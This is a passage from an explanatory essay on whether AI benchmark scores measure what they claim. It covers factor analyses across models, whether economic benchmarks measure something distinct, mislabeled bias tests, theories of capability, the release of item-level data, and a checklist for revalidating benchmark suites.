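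Kearns argues that a model of the scores should include size explicitly. His version has two large factors, which explain 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor. But he found almost the same split, 41% and 37%, when he put the scores on a logistic scale and left size out. So the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the change of scale, not the control for size. His version with size also predicted held-out tasks somewhat better than an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

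The general factor may be weakening among newer models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for those released in the next six months and 64% for later ones. These figures come from only eight, seven and four models, respectively. With four models, the first component would average roughly 60% even if the four tests were unrelated.

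A narrower range of models can produce the same decline. Suppose differences in general ability account for nine times as much of the variance on each of four tests as everything else combined. The tests then correlate with each other at 0.9, and the first component accounts for 92.5% of the variance. Among models whose general abilities are only a third as spread out, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%, even though the tests haven't changed. Epoch AI gives a real example. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, so they tend to correlate strongly with other benchmarks, whereas a reading test called Fiction.liveBench covers only models since December 2024.

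More recent data show no clear decline in the correlation between benchmarks. On a July 2026 leaderboard, Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks. It therefore seems too early to conclude that general ability has split into separate abilities.

### Two tests of the economic benchmarks

Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* tests whether benchmarks of paid or practical work measure something that other benchmarks miss. The data come from a leaderboard for which Artificial Analysis ran every model under one harness. Of 548 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, 421 had enough scores to include and 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu classed four benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work at a computer's command line), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (using software tools while talking to a simulated customer). The other eight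 covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One factor has over half of the shared variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| That factor tracks release date, and removing date lowers its share by at least 15 points | Date explains about half of its variation; the share falls by 14.9 points | First part supported, second part not |
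| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | The rule keeps only one factor | Not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | Squared error falls by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) | Supported |

The interval for the 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be zero or very large. Zhu still reported the result as a failure instead of moving the threshold.

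The structural test compares the components with those from random data of the same size. The second component needed a variance of 1.57 to count but had only 0.91. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks all loaded mainly on one of them. A harder set of command-line tasks and a test of broad knowledge also loaded mainly on that factor, both more strongly than either τ benchmark, so the factor is hard to interpret as economic ability.

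Zhu tested prediction by leaving out one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

The two tests give different results partly because a component that is too small for the rule to keep can still be very useful for prediction. In the four-test example, the rule also discards a component with a variance of 0.9. But the average of the other three tests explains only 53% of the variance in coding, while a prediction that can weight tool use separately explains 81%.

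The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks differ from the others, while the predictive test checks whether the whole set reflects more than one ability. The gain from using several factors was larger for the other eight benchmarks, averaging 0.048, so it isn't evidence that economic benchmarks are special.

A benchmark looks redundant rather than distinct when the others predict its scores well. If the other 11 benchmarks predicted GDPval perfectly, nobody would need to run it. Zhu acknowledges that showing what the four economic benchmarks add would require withholding all of them at once or predicting an outcome outside the leaderboard.

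### Tests that share a name

Psychologists have long checked whether measures agree by measuring several traits with several methods. Two measures of the same trait should correlate even if their methods differ, and more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this check to AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their makers claimed they measure, and dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems.

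Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly across the two categories as within them. Safety benchmarks had a different problem, since tests of the same concept, such as bias, often correlated only weakly. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are poorly built, because the term "bias" may cover several different things. In that case, though, a good score on one bias test is weak evidence of how a model would score on the others.

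Desai and colleagues estimated how much sharing a format and sharing a concept each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. Format had the larger effect, at 0.275 compared with 0.138 for concept. Benchmarks scored by an AI model were especially similar to one another, so they may partly measure how well a model's style suits AI judges.

They also tested whether particular benchmarks were mislabeled. In BBQ, a bias test, a model might read that Maria and John go to the gym together, then be asked who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain the answer. A model might reply "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score in recent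 commercial releases.

The comparison doesn't control for general ability, so BBQ scores may track overall model quality rather than reasoning specifically. Either way, a higher score is poor evidence that a model has become less biased. The method does support the label on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Its scores tracked those on other tests of excessive refusal far more closely than those on any capability test.

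### Outcomes outside the test

Agreement among benchmarks can't show that any of them predicts useful work. Zhu describes a study by Wan and colleagues in which occupation-specific benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks in most comparisons. But GDPval is also a benchmark, and the study covered only ten models. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95.

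A stronger test would use an outcome that people already record, such as the share of a model's code changes that a company accepts. The benchmark's makers would first predict that share from a general index, then add the benchmark score and see whether predictions for later models improve. If they don't, the benchmark may still measure the ability, but the index alone predicts that company's acceptance rate at least as well.

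Companies mostly deploy models with good scores, which narrows the range of scores among deployed models and weakens the correlation between scores and performance in deployment, as in the example above. Records of individual tasks are more useful than a single success rate for each model because they can show, for instance, whether a model that fails long-document items also fails on large codebases.

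### Stating a theory of the ability

A test maker can explain away almost any of these results if the claim is vague enough. Jo and Wilson argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) that a score is evidence of an ability only under some theory of how the ability produces answers, and that evaluators should state their theory. Using an average score means assuming that every item is equally informative, an assumption that item response theory doesn't require.

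Other theories describe separate skills, and the same answers can support different conclusions depending on how an item combines those skills. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a model that can only add will solve it only by luck, and a wrong answer means the model probably lacks at least one of the two skills. If an item can be solved by several methods and any one skill is enough, a wrong answer suggests that the model lacks all of them.

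Most theories from human testing also treat errors as random, but AI models' answers shift systematically with wording, settings and context. When a benchmark has only one wording per question, its makers can't separate the difficulty of the question from the effect of the wording. Jo and Wilson propose testing natural rewordings, and explicitly assume that the effects of rewording average out to zero.

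They also offer an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record such choices. They don't think that any one theory is always best, so a developer could choose the one that makes its results look best. Publishing the theory before the results reduces that risk. Held-out answers can then help evaluators choose between theories, as they did when Hardy and colleagues compared six structures.

### Item results and the cost to secrecy

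Total scores are not enough to check most of these theories. Factor analysis of items, tests of wording and comparisons between model generations all require each model's answer to each item. Every benchmark run produces this data, but evaluators usually discard it after calculating the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes a common format that records the original item, the exact input the model received, its settings, its response and the score. The paper's archive covers 444 models, but each dataset includes only 11 to 252 of them.

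Publishing everything would make the items available for training. According to the paper, this problem is manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated scores. For a secret test, a reasonable compromise is to publish only a table marking each answer right or wrong, with the item numbers scrambled. This is enough for factor analysis and for finding items whose difficulty has drifted. Without the scrambling, a provider that kept the questions could use the published marks to learn which of its answers were right.

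Independent reviewers need to see the items, not just the table, to find a wrong answer key or judge whether an item fits the claim.

Outsiders also need to know who has access to a secret test. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI disclosed this until OpenAI released o3. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but people who read the o3 score at the time couldn't take into account the risk that it had.

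### Repeating the checks for each generation

Evidence from last year's models may not apply to new ones, so a suite's makers should repeat the checks with every generation:

1. Write down the claim, the theory behind it and the result that would count against it.
2. Have experts who don't know the models' results review a random sample of items.
3. Run the new models and several older ones under the same harness, counting each base model once.
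4. Calculate correlations with tests of the same ability and of different ones, both among all models and within one release period, and control for size where developers publish it.
5. Repeat part of the test with another answer format and other wordings.
6. Predict held-out items and an outside outcome, using a general index as the baseline.
7. Publish the item results, including those of failed checks.

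The makers should set the exact thresholds in step 1. Reasonable definitions of failure would be:

| Check | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Many items don't need the claimed ability | Replace the items or narrow the claim |
| Agreement | The test agrees more with tests of another ability than with those of its own | Change the label |
| Format | Another answer format changes the ranking by more than chance would | Report each format separately |
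| Structure | One scale no longer predicts new models' answers as well as several | Report several scores |
| Prediction | The score adds nothing to a general index | Drop the claim about that outcome |

Many checks will be inconclusive. The makers need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.6, and there may not be that many independent models in one release period. They should report inconclusive results as undecided rather than as passes, and rely more on item-level comparisons, which have hundreds of data points per model.

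A test may still be useful when its score fails to support a particular claim. For example, if BBQ's accuracy score fails as a measure of bias, it can still show which models recognize that a passage doesn't contain the answer.

Most benchmark makers can afford these checks. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to run all 56 benchmarks, and they released the results. The makers of a new benchmark can run it on a subset of the same models and compare its results with the released ones, which takes much less computing time. They would have to add current models themselves, because models from an earlier generation can't show whether the test still works for the next.
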